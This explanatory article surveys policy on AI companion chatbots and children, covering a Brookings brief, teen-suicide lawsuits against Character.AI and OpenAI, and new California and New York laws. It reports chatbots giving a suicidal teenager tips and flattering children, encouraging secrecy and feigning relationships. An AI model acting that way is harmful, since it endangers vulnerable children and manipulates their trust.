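Penuel's review of the January report criticizes it for giving decision makers many recommendations but too little help in evaluating or implementing them, and little clarity about who should carry them out, according to the National Education Policy Center's 12 March announcement.

Brookings' brief from the same month largely addresses the last point. Its table lists eight groups, including governments, technology companies, families and students, and shows which should lead and which should support each recommendation. The text also names who could take many of the individual steps.

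The rest of Penuel's objection still stands. The brief does not rank the recommendations, estimate their costs or define success, and it encourages everyone to choose at least one. A school that can fund only one project cannot tell from the brief whether evenings for parents or a more challenging chatbot would do more for students' friendships. Naming a leader also doesn't give that leader a reason to act. A company may lose income if children spend less time on its product, so the recommendation to reduce that time probably depends on legal pressure.

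### Lawsuits and Character.AI's age limit

That pressure began before the report came out, with lawsuits over teenagers' deaths. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in Florida. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager, sued OpenAI. Raine had died by suicide that year after receiving tips from ChatGPT, Lecher reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (2026).

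These cases involve acute danger, especially from what a chatbot tells a child who is thinking of suicide. They are a strong reason for better crisis safeguards, but they are not evidence that ordinary use makes children worse at friendship, a much less serious harm that could affect far more children.

In October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 the following month. This goes further than anything Brookings asks of companion apps, because it removes the companion instead of redesigning it. If the age checks work, minors will no longer be flattered by companions on that app, grow attached to them or lose time to them. But teenagers can move to another chatbot, and a study of what they did next would show whether those who lose a companion spend more time with people.

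### Laws in California and New York

California's first law on companion chatbots, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. According to Eichen and Leong's *Adam's Law* (2026), it required companies to disclose that the chatbot was AI and to have a procedure for handling suicide and self-harm. For users they knew to be minors, companies also had to limit sexual content and suggest a break every three hours. A child whose daily use matched the average in the British survey would probably never see that reminder.

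A draft of SB 243 would have gone further by requiring reasonable steps against manipulative strategies for maximising engagement, according to a July 2025 analysis by the California State Assembly. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a separate bill, AB 1064. In his veto message, which the California Legislature quotes, he said he wanted to protect children without effectively banning the technology, and promised to work on a new bill.

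Newsom signed that bill, SB 1119, on 10 September 2026. It is known as Adam's Law, after Raine, and OpenAI supports it. Most of its requirements start on 1 July 2027. Companies that allow children to use companion chatbots will have to assess risks before release, undergo independent audits and follow stricter crisis procedures. By default, children will have time limits, no notifications and limited chatbot memory, and only a parent will be able to change these settings, according to the California State Senate.

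New York went further in restricting what chatbots may say to children. ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026) reports that a law signed on 28 October bans 12 kinds of behaviour by companion chatbots towards anyone under 18. A chatbot may not flatter a child, encourage secrecy or suggest that it has emotions or a real relationship with the child. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the state attorney general can sue companies that break it.

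The table separates protection against acute danger from possible effects on everyday social development.

| Measure | Where | Acute danger | Everyday social development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis referrals, alerts to parents | California | Could prevent suicide and self-harm | Little effect |
| Rules on sexual content | California, New York | Could prevent sexual harm | Little effect |
| Time limits, no notifications | California | May shorten harmful conversations | Could free time for other people |
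| Limited memory | California | Unclear | Could weaken attachment |
| No flattery | New York | Could stop a chatbot encouraging dangerous ideas | Could expose children to more disagreement |
| No claims of feelings or a relationship | New York | Could make manipulation harder | Could weaken attachment |
| No open-ended chat for minors | Character.AI | Could prevent dangerous conversations | Could reduce flattery, attachment and lost time |

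Nobody has yet measured how these rules affect children's friendships, so claims about their effects on everyday social development are predictions. California's risk assessments may not reveal much about these effects either. According to Eichen and Leong, companies must assess the risk of physical or financial harm, severe psychological harm, invasion of privacy and unlawful discrimination. A chatbot that left many children slightly worse at making up after a quarrel would probably pass such an assessment.

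New York's ban on flattery comes closest to what Brookings wants, but another part of the law could restrict antagonistic chatbots. In a summary written before the governor signed the bill, the law firm Fox Rothschild lists outputs framed as the AI's personal opinions among the banned features. A chatbot that says "I think you're being unfair to your parents" might break that rule. A company could avoid this by having the chatbot ask how the parents see the argument.

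Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit, told the Associated Press that several categories of prohibited behaviour are broad or undefined, which makes them hard to distinguish from ordinary responsiveness. For example, telling a nervous child that their apology is well written could be flattery or useful feedback.

### Objections and federal action

All these rules depend on knowing which users are children. California will require companies to determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children. New York will require companies to have more than one way to check age, including one that does not rely on government identification, and to delete the age data afterwards, as LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*.

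Alex Ambrose of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, considers age verification and blanket bans ineffective. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), Ambrose prefers parental controls, industry standards and safeguards against documented harms. Limiting safeguards to documented harms would make crisis procedures easier to justify than a ban on flattery, because there is still little evidence that flattery damages children's social skills.

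The Business Council of New York State objected to an earlier version of the New York bill because companies might withdraw or restrict learning tools that poorer students use in place of private tutors. This risk is greater if a law covers general chatbots as well as companions. But children also confide in general chatbots, and a law that exempted them would not cover this use. McQue (2026) reports in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* that technology companies have pushed for rules that exempt some of their key products.

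Congress has moved more slowly than the states. The House of Representatives passed a children's online safety package in June 2026, but its future is unclear, according to PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children's Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026). A Senate committee later advanced its own four proposals, covering addictive design and chatbots. Several senators had called the House package "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*.

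Two other Senate bills show the difference between everyday and acute harm. The sponsors of the SAFE KIDS Act, introduced in June, want to prevent unhealthy emotional dependence and exposure to harmful content, as Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026) reports. A bill that Senators Kim and Husted introduced in July would require safeguards for parents and ban chatbots from encouraging self-harm or engaging in romantic interactions with children, according to News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026).

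Researchers could survey teenagers in New York and in states without a ban on flattery before 1 January 2027 and again a year later, then compare how the two groups' friendships and handling of disagreements have changed. This comparison would fail if companies applied New York's rules nationwide, but researchers could then still compare American teenagers with those abroad.
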